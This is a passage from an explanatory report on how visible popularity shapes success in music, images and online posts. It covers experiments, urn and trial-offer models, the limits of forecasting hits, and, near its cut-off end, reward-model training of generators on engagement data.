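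Salganik's data fit this explanation fairly well. In experiment 1, 30.2% of listens led to a download when counts were visible and 29.3% when they weren't, so the counts had little effect on whether people downloaded a song they had heard. But in the repeat with older participants, the figures were 19.3% with counts and 14.3% without. Those listeners may have used the counts to find better songs, or they may have liked songs more because others had already chosen them.

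There are also two reasons for caution about the null result. First, everyone who saw download counts saw the same fixed counts from the control group. Participants' downloads therefore could not influence later participants, and the highest counts belonged to songs that participants were likely to prefer anyway. Second, the test was not very sensitive. By a rough calculation, a song with 10% of the downloads would have had to gain or lose about six percentage points for the change to be statistically significant.

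Still, social influence seems to be strongest where there are far more works than anyone can try. Luck mattered less in the repeat of Music Lab, where people listened to more songs, and Hashemi and colleagues found that their simulated listeners herded less when they could assess twelve songs instead of four. Cheap generation widens the gap between what is available and what people can try, because it adds works without giving people more time.

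### Strange animals and local fashions

Epstein and colleagues also ran their own market of AI-generated works. Their website used an image generator to blend two animals, such as a hammerhead shark and a macaw. Visitors could breed new hybrids, name them, and "feed" the ones they liked, which counted as a vote. Visitors had never seen these creatures before, so they had no favourites when they arrived.

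The researchers created sixteen worlds, all starting with the same 47 animals, and assigned visitors to them at random. In half of the worlds, visitors saw each animal's vote count, and animals with more votes appeared larger. In the other half, all animals started at the same size and had no counts. Within each half, four worlds displayed the animals in a list, and four in a "cloud" that fitted all of them on the screen at once. The lists were in order of votes whether or not the counts were visible, so earlier visitors had some indirect influence even on the "independent" visitors who saw lists. But using the same ordering in both halves also helps separate the effect of visible popularity from that of list position, which experiment 2 of Music Lab couldn't do.

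Over two months in 2020, 549 people cast 2,370 votes. Visible popularity raised the Gini coefficient by 0.077, from about 0.62 in the lists without counts. It also raised unpredictability by 0.010, from about 0.016. The cloud layout also increased inequality but had no detectable effect on unpredictability.

Epstein and colleagues could also compare what kinds of animal won, because other visitors had recorded whether each animal had eyes, legs, scales and other features. Without popularity signals, most worlds favoured creatures with a head, eyes and a nose, often rather like dogs. With the signals, several worlds instead favoured underwater creatures with none of these features. The average distance between worlds on the researchers' map of body features rose from about 0.041 to 0.073. The animals within each world also became more diverse.

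This is probably because people who choose independently tend to fall back on preferences they share with almost everyone. When a strange creature happens to get a few early votes, its visible popularity gives later visitors a reason to look at it again, and a local fashion can start. Without visible popularity, the same votes would have little effect. Luck can therefore help unusual works as well as hurt good ones, and a generator trained only on what people like in isolation might never find the eyeless fish.

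These results are less secure than those of Music Lab. Each world had only about 34 voters. The researchers had planned for at least 1,000 people but stopped early, and they changed their measure of unpredictability after the fact. The finding on divergence also depends on the measure used. Across all sixteen worlds, one alternative measure showed a borderline effect and another showed none, although all three measures agreed when the researchers looked only at the lists. The increase in inequality is the firmest result because the researchers had specified that test in advance.

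### When the audience also makes the works

The songs in Music Lab stayed the same, but real creators look at what is popular and adjust what they make next. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, built a market where participants could do this. Each of the 1,008 participants saw up to twelve recent black-and-white images on a 16 × 16 grid. They picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the result to the market for the next person. The researchers told them to maximize the chance that later participants would pick their image.

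The experiment had 128 separate chains of 60 steps each. In half of them, participants could see how often others had picked each image. Each of these chains was paired with one that started from the same image but didn't show popularity.

As in the earlier experiments, success was more unequal when people could see what was popular. The Gini coefficient was 0.69, compared with 0.61 when they couldn't. From Gautheron and colleagues' estimates of how people chose, choices based on popularity seem to have replaced random ones, while people relied on the images themselves about as much as before, so this herding was milder than the word suggests.

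Even so, when popularity was visible, the images on offer at any one time were more alike, and the chains took longer to move away from their starting points. People also edited more cautiously, with 16% lower odds of turning the image into something fundamentally different. If 30% of edits had been this disruptive without popularity information, for example, about 26% would have been with it. The odds that an edit enlarged or extended an existing pattern were 18% higher. Gautheron and colleagues connect this with "cultural runaway", in which makers keep exaggerating whatever features successful works happen to have. The experiment showed a slight pull towards the kind of exaggeration that Aransentin expects from automated optimizers, even though nobody in it was running A/B tests.

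The lower diversity seems to contradict the results with hybrid animals, where visible popularity made worlds more diverse. The difference may come from how people made new works. Every drawing was a small modification of an earlier one, so when many people picked the same popular image, the market filled up with variations of it. Visitors to the animal website, by contrast, could generate a completely new hybrid at any time. If this is right, the effect of popularity on AI-made content will depend partly on whether makers use their tools to vary existing hits or to make something new. The makers of AI videos in China whom Tang and colleagues studied mostly varied existing hits.

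Visible popularity also affected the quality of the images, as rated by a separate group of people who took no part in the market. For roughly the first 48 steps, images from the chains with visible popularity scored lower on aesthetics and creativity. The gap shrank in the last twelve steps and may have reversed, but the evidence for a reversal is weak (p = 0.14).

Gautheron and colleagues' suggested explanation is that bold editing helps while images are still poor, because most changes improve them, but once images are good, most changes make them worse and it helps to copy a popular image and alter little. In their simple mathematical model, caution slows improvement at first and protects quality later. The ratings fit the model, but a longer experiment would be needed to show that the later advantage of caution is real. The participants also never learned how their own images had done,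 whereas someone who posts videos for a living can check the numbers every hour and adjust the next video.

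## How early luck becomes lasting success

Each world in Music Lab stopped after about 700 participants, so nobody knows how its ranking would have looked after seven million. Mathematical models can be used to estimate what happens in a market that large, if their assumptions about how people choose are roughly right.

### An urn with two songs

The simplest model is a game named after the mathematician George Pólya. A jar, or urn, starts with one white ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball without looking, puts it back along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats.

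Each ball can stand for a download. Suppose "Harbour" and "Lanterns" are equally good and have one download each, and each song's chance of getting the next download equals its share of the downloads so far. The first new download is equally likely to go to either song. If "Lanterns" gets it, "Lanterns" has two of the three downloads, so its chance of getting the next one is 2/3. Its chance of getting both new downloads is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. "Harbour" has the same chance, which leaves a 1/3 chance that each song gets one.

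The chance that "Lanterns" also wins the third is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. It can win exactly two by winning the first two and losing the third, or by splitting the first two and winning the third. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, also 1/4. By symmetry, all four possible results are equally likely.

This pattern holds for any number of new downloads. Any particular order in which "Lanterns" gets *a* new downloads and "Harbour" gets *b* has probability *a*!*b*!/(*n* + 1)!, where *n* = *a* + *b*. There are *n*!/(*a*!*b*!) such orders, so each of the *n* + 1 possible totals has probability 1/(*n* + 1). After 999 new downloads, a split of 999 to 0 is as likely as 500 to 499. If listeners had chosen by tossing coins, each song would almost always have received between 450 and 550. In the urn, one of two identical songs ends up with at least three quarters of the downloads half of the time.

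The shares do settle down, and the first few downloads largely determine where. When "Lanterns" leads by two downloads to one, its final share averages 67%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. When it leads by 200 to 100, the average is still 67%, but the standard deviation is under three points.

### Three regimes

Real songs differ in quality, and a site shows some of them more prominently than others. The trial-offer model adds both, with separate steps for trying a work and downloading it. The chance of trying work i is

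vᵢ dᵢʳ / Σⱼ vⱼ dⱼʳ,

where vᵢ is the visibility of its position on the page, dᵢ is its number of downloads so far, and r is the feedback strength. If one song has twice as many downloads as another in an equally visible position, people are 2ʳ times as likely to try it. That is 1.4 times as likely if r is 0.5, twice if r is 1, and four times if r is 2. Someone who has tried the work then downloads it with probability qᵢ, its quality. The chance that the next download goes to work i is therefore

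pᵢ = vᵢ qᵢ dᵢʳ / Σⱼ vⱼ qⱼ dⱼʳ.

This has the same form as Catovic's equation, with visibility added. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2014) uses a version for Music Lab in which r is 1 and αAᵢ + dᵢ replaces dᵢ, where Aᵢ is the song's appeal and α is a constant. Appeal then acts like extra downloads that each song starts with, so it matters most at the start and less as real downloads accumulate.

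*Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2015) works out what happens in the long run if the site never changes the order of the works. The result depends on whether r is below, equal to or above 1.

If r is below 1, the market settles at a split that anyone who knows the qualities and visibilities can calculate. At that point each song gets the same share of new downloads as it has of old ones. For two equally visible songs with H and L downloads, this means H/L = (q_H/q_L)(H/L)ʳ, and therefore

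H/L = (q_H/q_L)^(1/(1−r)).

If "Harbour" is 10% better and r is 0.5, it ends up with 1.1² = 1.21 times as many downloads, or 55% of the total. If r is 0.9, it gets 1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 times as many, or 72%. Feedback exaggerates the difference in quality but doesn't reverse it. Maldonado and colleagues prove that if every work starts with some downloads, the market reaches this split with probability one, so initial appeal and early luck don't affect the final shares.

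If r is exactly 1, the share of the work with the highest product of visibility and quality tends to 100%. When all works are equally visible, this is the best work. But a song that is 10% worse will win if its permanent position on the page makes people 20% more likely to try it. If works tie exactly, the model becomes Pólya's urn again and chance decides the split between them.

If r is above 1, the calculated split still exists, but it is unstable, so small moves away from it tend to grow. For two equally visible songs, it marks a tipping point. If "Harbour" is 10% better and r is 1.1, "Lanterns" needs a lead of about 2.6 to one to be on course to win. If r is 2, it needs only 1.1 to one. Chance can still push the market back across the tipping point, but this gets less likely as the download counts grow. Eventually one song gets every further download, and it may be the worse one.

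The theorems are less complete for markets with more than two works. Maldonado and colleagues prove that market shares eventually settle and that a split in which every work keeps a share is unstable, but they rule out only some of the splits in which a few works keep a share. Their simulations suggest that one work usually wins. In 40 simulated markets with the same 50 songs and r at 1.25, different songs came to dominate. When r was between 0.5 and 1, the results hardly varied from market to market.

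The economist W. Brian Arthur made this kind of outcome famous as "lock-in". In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he considered buyers who choose one after another between two technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Some buyers prefer one technology and some the other. If by chance many of the first kind arrive early, their technology becomes so useful that even buyers with the opposite taste choose it, and every later buyer does the same. This is the usual story of how VHS beat Betamax. A song doesn't play better because other people own it, although Adler argued that popular songs have a weaker advantage of the same kind, because people can discuss them with friends. Arthur's theory therefore shows that lock-in can happen, but not that r is above 1 for music or video.

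### A ten-to-one head start

If r is 1, the better song wins in the long run, but the long run can be absurdly long. Suppose again that "Harbour" is 10% better and equally visible. Whenever the downloads of "Lanterns" grow by 1%, those of "Harbour" grow by about 1.1%. In symbols, dH/H = 1.1 · dL/L, and the solution is

H/H₀ = (L/L₀)^1.1,

where H₀ and L₀ are the starting counts. So "Harbour" grows as the rival's growth to the power 1.1.

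If "Lanterns" instead starts with ten downloads and "Harbour" with one, they draw level at x downloads each, where x = (x/10)^1.1. This gives x^0.1 = 10^1.1, so x = 10¹¹. Each song would need a hundred billion downloads, or about twelve for every person alive.

The calculation assumes average growth and ignores chance, which matters a lot while "Harbour" has only one download. By a rough estimate, one in fifteen such songs would catch up by luck before both songs had a million downloads. If the counts start at 100 and 1,000, chance matters much less, and with average growth the songs would draw level only at 10¹³ downloads.

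A larger difference in quality lets the better song catch up much sooner. If "Harbour" is 50% better, it makes up the ten-to-one deficit when both songs have 1,000 downloads, and if it is twice as good, when both have only 100. Under this model, a bad start is a serious risk for a generator whose songs are only slightly better than its rivals', but a small one if its songs are clearly better.

The value of r matters just as much. The table keeps the 10% advantage in quality and the ten-to-one deficit, and again ignores chance.

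| Feedback strength r | Downloads each when "Harbour" draws level | Long-run share of "Harbour" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no feedback) | 100 | 52% |
| 0.5 | about 610 | 55% |
| 0.9 | about 710,000 | 72% |
| 1 | 100 billion | 100% |
| 1.1 | never | 0% |

The theorems put 0.9 in the same regime as 0.5, but for most songs 0.9 would look more like lock-in, because few songs ever get 710,000 downloads.

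The better song can trail for a very long time even when neither song has a head start. If both songs begin with one download and r is 1, the worse song is ahead in about 35% of markets after 1,000 total downloads, and in just over a fifth after a million. *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) studies when the last tie occurs, after which one side leads for good. Its results imply that, for these two songs, the chance of another tie after t downloads eventually falls no faster than t^−0.1. At that rate, downloads must grow a thousandfold to halve the chance.

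Such contests are long, but one song stays ahead most of the time. Jiang and colleagues show that when the songs are tied, the chance that they will ever tie again is at most 2/2.1, or about 95%. This limits the expected number of ties to about 21, however long the contest lasts.

Real audiences run out much sooner. Most people download a song at most once, and a video about this week's joke has perhaps a few days before everyone has seen it or lost interest. In the models, novelty never fades, and old downloads keep attracting new ones forever. Once real people lose interest, the ranking at that moment becomes final. Fading novelty eventually removes an undeserving leader, but by then its better rival is old too, so the next new song benefits instead.

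A short contest also favors appeal over quality. Maldonado and colleagues cite a result by Altszyler and colleagues that, in markets that run for a limited time, a work can keep the same final share as its quality falls if its appeal rises exponentially. Suppose "Lanterns" is the worse song and its downloads grow a hundredfold before interest fades. By the head-start formula, it needs about 1.6 times the starting appeal of "Harbour" to finish level, or 2.5 times if its downloads grow ten-thousandfold. A company that optimizes titles and covers may therefore do better with works that are popular for a weekend than with works that people keep discovering for years.

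### How strong is the feedback?

The values of r in theoretical papers are often assumptions. In *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets*, for example, Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2025) run simulations with values between 0.2 and 0.5 without estimating r from data. The Music Lab model that Abeliuk and colleagues use assumes r is 1 once real downloads outweigh initial appeal, and it reproduces the experiments' main conclusions.

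The model can also be checked against one song. Maldonado and colleagues give α as 200 for Music Lab. If a song's appeal is its share of all listens when no counts are visible, an average song starts with the equivalent of about four downloads. With that start, and ignoring differences in quality, the download count of "This Upcoming Winter" should have a standard deviation of about eleven between worlds, as it does in Salganik's data. One song can't confirm the model, and somewhat weaker feedback with less initial appeal might fit equally well.

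Other experiments point to weaker feedback. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt uses several of them to argue that crowds usually correct their early mistakes. He points out that lock-in requires more than people following the crowd. A worse option keeps its lead only if its share among new choosers is at least as large as its share among earlier ones.

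Suppose that 15% of people would choose option A over option B on their own, but 95% of the first group happened to choose A. If seeing this leads 55% of the next group to choose A, social influence has had a large effect. But if the two groups are the same size, A's total share has fallen from 95% to 75%. Each later group sees a smaller majority for A and chooses it less often, until B takes the lead.

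Even the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments fit this pattern. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants gave the wrong answer 37% of the time, which is high for such an easy question but far below the actors' 100%. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9%.

Some of the results that van de Rijt reanalyzes allow a rough estimate of r. If a project with k times the visible support of an equal rival attracts m times as much new support, then r is ln m / ln k. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues gave randomly chosen projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter either one or four donations. Those given four received 1.91 times as many further donations as those given one, so r is about 0.47. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the true value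 could be close to zero. In an experiment with online petitions by Helen Margetts and colleagues, 67% of people were willing to sign a petition with over a million signatures, against 62% for one with fewer than 100, which gives an r of about 0.01. But these people already had the petition in front of them, so the experiment didn't test whether popularity affects what people choose to try, which is where it mattered most in Music Lab.

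The same problem affects van de Rijt's own experiment, although its result is striking. More than 5,000 people recruited online chose between two options in each of seven pairs, including wallpapers, pieces of music and fictional election candidates. Without popularity counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option in each pair. He then showed participants false counts that gave that option about 93% of earlier choices. The first 100 people chose it about half of the time. Later participants chose it less often, and the other option ended up with a majority in all seven pairs.

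Another group saw true counts that started at zero, and the weaker option got 37% of their choices on average, the same as without counts. If r had been 0.5, its share should have fallen towards 26%. Feedback was therefore very weak when people could easily compare both options.

In Music Lab, which had 48 songs rather than two, the better songs also gained ground over time. Partway through a follow-up experiment, Salganik and Watts swapped the download counts shown for the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap gave the worse song a false lead. Van de Rijt found that this lead shrank in all 20 pairs, in both worlds where the swap took place. This is evidence against strong lock-in, but it doesn't show that r is below 1, because better songs also gain ground when r is exactly 1, though they take far longer to catch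 up.

He argues only that the order of popularity eventually follows the order of quality. He accepts that popularity can greatly exaggerate differences in quality, and that correcting the order can take long enough for someone to profit from an undeserved lead. Both points matter to a record label, because the best song in its market can still become popular too late, or win by too little to be a hit.

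### When correction fails

Crowds in some other experiments did stay with the worse option. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, trace much of the difference to how much more often people choose an option when it is just ahead than when it is just behind. Suppose people choose A, the worse option, 45% of the time when A and B are equally popular, 38% when A is slightly behind and 52% when it is slightly ahead. Once A gets a narrow majority, it can keep it indefinitely. The 14-point jump is larger than B's natural advantage of 10 points (55% against 45%), and Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that this is enough to make lock-in possible.

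They tested the rule on 57 questions from three experiments, including van de Rijt's. For 27 of the 28 questions where the jump was larger than the natural advantage, the less attractive option finished with a majority in at least one run. This happened for only five of the other 29. Some runs had just 100 people, so a few of these majorities might have disappeared if the runs had continued.

Lock-in was most common in an experiment by Michael Macy and colleagues, where people gave their views on social issues after learning whether Democrats or Republicans had agreed more often so far. They weren't told by how much, so a tiny lead had the same effect as a huge one. Although political loyalty is a stronger motive than taste in wallpaper, a "number one" badge also hides the size of a lead, so it might cause more lock-in than an exact count. The trial-offer formula has no sudden jump in influence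 when the lead changes hands, so no single value of r can describe this behaviour. The formula also can't produce a stable 52% majority for the worse of two equally visible works, because when r is above 1, one of them takes everything.

Correction can also fail because people never see the better option. In another version of van de Rijt's experiment, each participant saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen A, the computer recorded A as the participant's choice too. When A's share is x, and a fraction p of those who see both options pick A, the chance that the next choice is A is

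x² + 2x(1 − x)p.

This is larger than x whenever p is above one half. The worse option locked in for two of the seven pairs, the election candidates and a set of environmental ideas. In both pairs, people had clearly preferred the other option when they saw no counts.

A feed that selects posts by popularity limits people's choices in a similar way. Suppose the platform in the trial-offer model makes each work's visibility, vᵢ, proportional to its downloads, dᵢ, raised to the power b. Then vᵢdᵢʳ becomes proportional to dᵢ^(r+b), and Zhu and colleagues show that the market behaves as if the feedback strength were r + b. If listeners have an r of 0.47 and the platform adds 0.6, the total is 1.07, which is high enough that early luck can permanently decide the winner. Experiments that measure only how people react to visible counts would miss the platform's contribution.

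Zhu and colleagues also model creators who earn more when more people try their work. A popular creator then has reason to spend more on quality, which makes the work still more popular. This lowers the feedback strength at which early luck can have lasting effects. If cost rises with the square of quality, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5, because quality then grows in proportion to the attention a creator gets. An r of 0.47, as on Kickstarter, would be just below the new threshold.

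## How much of a work's success can be predicted in advance

The models of early luck take each song's quality as given, but a record label has to estimate it. Its forecasts may fail because it has too little data or a poor model, both of which it can improve. Success may also be inherently unpredictable, in which case some error remains however much the label learns. Martin, Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these two causes in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*.

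### A ceiling on forecasts

A common measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variance in success that the forecasts explain. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for someone who always predicts the average. If S is a work's success and K is everything that anyone could know before its release, the best possible value is

R²max = 1 − E[Var(S | K)] / Var(S).

The numerator is the variance that remains among works that look identical beforehand, averaged over all works. The denominator is the total variance.

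Suppose half of a label's songs are strong and half are weak. Depending on luck, a strong song gets either 10,000 or 50,000 plays, and a weak one gets either none or 20,000, with equal chances. Strong songs average 30,000 plays and are always 20,000 away from that, so their variance is 20² = 400, counting in thousands of plays. Weak songs are always 10,000 away from their average, so their variance is 10² = 100. The mean of these two variances is 250, and the variance of all the songs together is 350. The share of the variance that can be predicted in advance is therefore at most 1 − 250/350, or about 0.29.

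If a record label can't tell strong songs from weak ones, its predictions have an R² of 0. A listener survey that sorts 80% of the songs correctly would raise R² to 0.10, and a perfect survey would raise it to 0.29, the most that any research before release could achieve. Even then, the label's typical error would be only 15% smaller than if it had predicted 20,000 plays for every song.

In the Music Lab experiment, researchers released the same songs to eight separate groups of listeners, so they could directly measure the variation in success that the songs themselves didn't explain. Real platforms have only one history, so Martin and colleagues had to estimate the limit on prediction indirectly. They first made the best forecasts they could and then simulated a market that they could rerun.

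### Predicting retweets

One study tried to predict how many retweets a tweet would get. It used 852 million tweets from February 2015, posted by about 52 million users, that linked to any of 100 popular English-language websites. Fewer than 3% of the tweets got retweets from ten or more users. The models learned from the first three weeks of the month and made predictions for the last.

Models that used only information about the content, such as the website, the subject and the time of posting, had an R² close to zero. Adding the success of earlier tweets of the same link left it below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave an R² of almost 0.2. When Martin and colleagues added the average number of retweets that the user's last 200 tweets had received, R² rose to 0.42. It reached 0.48 on a subset of 183 million tweets for which they had every feature. That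 average alone predicted almost as well as all the features together.

A user's track record is nearly the same for every tweet they post in a given week, so it can predict that a celebrity will get more retweets than a plumber, but not which of the celebrity's tweets will do best. Most of the 0.48 is useless to a company that is posting AI-made content from a new account or choosing which of its drafts to publish.

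The result for content is also less discouraging than it looks, because the models used only crude measures of content. They included a tweet's topic, inferred from the words in the linked page's title, but not whether the tweet was funny. Martin and colleagues suspected that most of the unexplained variance was randomness, partly because extra features had improved the predictions so little. But that small improvement is weak evidence of randomness when the features are this crude.

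They tested the idea more directly by simulating a network of 7 million users in which posts spread like a disease. Each user who shared a post had a fixed chance of passing it on to each neighbour. They ran every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of infectiousness 1,000 times, for a total of eight billion runs.

When all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could reach an R² of about 0.93, because success depended mostly on how well connected the first user was, which the forecaster knew. When infectiousness typically varied by 15% from post to post, the maximum R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact infectiousness. This is probably because more infectious posts spread further and have more variable results, like the label's strong songs. Imperfect knowledge also lowered R². In one set of runs, R² fell from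 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in judging infectiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits on prediction are probably not far from the R² of 0.48 they achieved. Their simulation shows that a limit can exist even for a forecaster who knows everything. Where that limit lies is much less certain, because it depends on how much real posts differ in infectiousness, which nobody had measured. R² is also sensitive to outliers, so a few enormous cascades can change it a lot in a heavy-tailed market.

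### Hit songs

Hit song science is the attempt to predict from a recording whether a song will be a hit. Companies were already selling such forecasts when Dhanaraj and Logan (2005), in *Automatic Prediction of Hit Songs*, tested the idea on about 1,700 songs, 91 of which had reached number one in the United States, Britain or Australia. Their best classifier, which used both sound and lyrics, scored a randomly chosen hit above a randomly chosen non-hit 69% of the time.

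The researchers concluded that the companies' claims could not simply be dismissed. But 91 hits is a small sample, and the most useful clue in the lyrics was the absence of words typical of heavy metal or peaceful "new age" music. The classifier may mostly have learned which genres rarely top the charts.

Pachet and Roy (2008), in *Hit Song Science is Not yet a Science*, ran a much larger test with 32,978 songs. Trained listeners had given each song 632 yes-or-no labels for things like mood, instruments and popularity. Pachet and Roy trained separate classifiers on two sets of audio features and on the human labels to predict whether a song's popularity was low, medium or high. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

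For highly popular songs, every classifier scored 3 or 4, and random guessing scored 3. The classifiers did somewhat better than guessing at low popularity (up to 41 against 27) and medium popularity (up to 38 against 22), so Pachet and Roy's conclusion that popularity is "practically not learnt" is a little too strong in general, but it holds for hits. The same methods could learn some subjective qualities, since they recognized a nostalgic mood with a score of 48, against 6 for guessing.

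Later researchers got better results on easier questions. University of Bristol's *Can science predict a hit song?* describes a study of 50 years of British charts that tried to distinguish songs that peaked in the top five from those that peaked between 30 and 40. Its model allowed for changes in musical taste, and the researchers argued that prediction may well be feasible. *An Analysis of Classification Approaches for Hit Song Prediction* (Zhao, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) reports 89% accuracy in picking out top-ten songs from the Billboard Hot 100, the main American chart. Metadata such as genre and "popularity continuity" helped more than features of the music or lyrics. Both studies compared songs that were already in the charts, which almost no song ever reaches.

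AI-made songs are a cleaner test because most of them have no famous singer or record label behind them. In *APEX*, Husain and Herremans (2026) trained a model on the audio of over 211,000 songs from the music generators Suno and Udio. On new songs, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.35 with a score based on streams and 0.41 with one based on likes. Squaring these gives R² values of roughly 0.12 and 0.17. Training the model to rate musicality, memorability and other aesthetic qualities as well didn't noticeably improve its popularity predictions.

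A correlation of 0.35 is useful, but not for picking hits. If predictions and results both follow bell curves, a song in the predicted top 1% has about a 7% chance of being in the actual top 1%. This is seven times better than chance, but about 13 out of 14 such picks still miss the top 1%. The scores also leave out most of the difference between a success and a hit, because they depend on a song's rank. A song that ranks above 99% of the others scores 97 out of 100, so a song with a hundred times as many streams can score at most three points more.

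### Language models as judges

Newer models can analyze a headline or a video, which the Twitter models of 2016 could not. They do best at predicting how people respond to something once they see it.

The website Upworthy used to show visitors different headlines for the same article and count the clicks. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, took 190 of these tests that had a clear winner and asked language models to rate how likely a reader was to click on each headline. GPT-4.1 picked the winner 62% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 55%. Random guessing would be right about 30% of the time in a larger sample that includes these tests. On average, the click rate of GPT-4.1's choice was 65% of the way from the worst headline's rate to the best's. When the models were asked to play ten different kinds of reader, their accuracy fell to 42% and 39%.

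The tests date from 2013 to 2015 and are public, so the models may have seen some of the results in training. Only 190 of the 1,695 tests in the collection had a winner clear enough to pass Maiorano's strict statistical screen, so in most cases there may have been little to predict.

Training on past results can matter more than general ability for predicting success. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied Reddit posts that linked to YouTube videos. It compared pairs of posts made in the same community within six minutes of each other, chosen so that a more popular video couldn't explain the result. From the titles alone, GPT-4o picked the more successful post 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, got 74% after training on about 20,000 such pairs.

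Hu and colleagues excluded close contests from these pairs by requiring the winner to have at least twice the loser's score and a lead of 20 points. They also left out titles that users had copied almost word for word from YouTube. When they put the copied titles back, BERT's accuracy fell to 65%. Many of the restored pairs had nearly the same wording but very different scores, so something other than the title, perhaps luck, must have caused the difference.

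The best recent result is for video. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models*, won a competition to predict what share of viewers would keep watching a Snapchat video for more than five seconds. Their system used only the opening images, the sound, the title and the description, with no data from viewers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the real figures, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.5, slightly above the best Twitter result.

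Each viewer mostly decides alone whether to watch a video for five seconds, and averaging over many viewers removes much of the chance from that measure. The size of the total audience also depends on who shares the video and how widely the platform shows it, so a video can keep 90% of its viewers and still not be a hit because only 200 people see it.

Social spread is still harder to predict. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) describes a model that compares Reddit posts with topics trending on Wikipedia. The model was most likely to miss viral posts that spread through a community's own humour, through outrage, or because people saw themselves in them. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), AI agents both wrote and read the posts. An agent's underlying model, its assigned persona, and the length and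 style of its posts together explained only 26% of the variance in how many comments those posts received. The analysis left out what the posts were about, so some of the remaining variance may also be predictable.

*HotComment* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for predicting the popularity of comments on three Chinese platforms. Comments count as popular if they are among the 15 most liked under an article or video and pass a further threshold, and as unpopular if they have ten likes or fewer. A trained predictor tells the two groups apart with 83% accuracy. Like Hu's pairs, the benchmark omits the middle of the popularity range, which makes the task easier than predicting the number of likes.

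The benchmark then uses this predictor to judge comments written by language models. One method, which looks up popular comments on similar content and imitates their style, raised Qwen2.5-14B's predicted popularity score from 77 to 82 out of 100. Wu and colleagues also had simulated users rate the comments, but no real readers rated them. Since the predictor learned from popular comments and the method imitates them, part of the gain may only reflect the new comments' resemblance to popular ones. The same problem can arise when a company uses such a predictor as a reward model to score a generator's outputs during training.

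GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the small models in these tests are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current systems can probably predict success better. It is hard to say how much better, because none of these tests measured how much success varies when the same work is released again. A score of 74% could therefore be close to the highest score possible or far below it.

### After the first hours

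Forecasts improve greatly once a work is out. Forecasters have long known that a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total revenue. Similarly, according to the literature review in *Beyond Beats* (2024), forecasts made before a song's release are relatively weak and improve with information from after the release.

Martin and colleagues call this "peeking", and Pólya's urn shows why it works so well. "Harbour" and "Lanterns" are equally good in that model, so nothing about the songs can predict the winner, and R² before release is zero. The variance of a song's final share is 1/12. After n new downloads, the variance that remains is on average 2/(n + 2) of that, so a forecaster who has watched them can reach

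R² = 1 − 2/(n + 2) = n/(n + 2).

This is 0.5 after two downloads, 0.8 after eight and 0.98 after 98. Because the two songs are equally good, the forecaster can soon predict almost exactly how the market will end up without learning anything about how to write a better song.

Martin and colleagues distinguish forecasts made before release from peeking. Before release, forecasters predict that a work will succeed because it has certain properties, which a maker can try to copy. When they peek, they predict that it "will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today". Peeking can still be worth a lot of money. A distributor can move a film onto more screens after a good opening weekend, and a label can spend its marketing budget on whichever song is already ahead. Someone who releases many works can wait and see which ones catch on.

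In real markets, early data usually reflect both quality and luck. Visible counts in the first Music Lab experiment mainly affected which songs people tried, so the share of early listeners who save a song is probably better evidence of its quality than the number of plays. If "Lanterns" has 10,000 plays after an hour and "Harbour" has 1,000, the app may have put "Lanterns" at the top of the page. But if 30% of the people who heard "Harbour" saved it, compared with 10% for "Lanterns", the label has evidence about the songs' quality that it can use for its next song.

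## How content generators are trained on engagement, and what they gain

Training on engagement data can make a content generator produce more of whatever did well, whereas a record label that learns which songs listeners save still needs musicians who can use that knowledge. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the system produces many outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards.

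### The training loop

Suppose a company wants a model that writes better song titles. The model writes several titles for the same song, and each title gets a score. To score them, the company either counts clicks from a live audience or uses a reward model to predict those clicks. The training algorithm then adjusts the generator so that high-scoring titles become slightly more likely and low-scoring ones slightly less likely, and the process repeats. Most developers, including Kuaishou, rely at least partly on predicted reactions.

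Developers often train the reward model on pairs. If title A got more clicks than title B under the same conditions, A should have the higher score. The standard formula turns two scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training adjusts the scores until this probability is high for the titles that actually won.

The generator's own training usually maximizes

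average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

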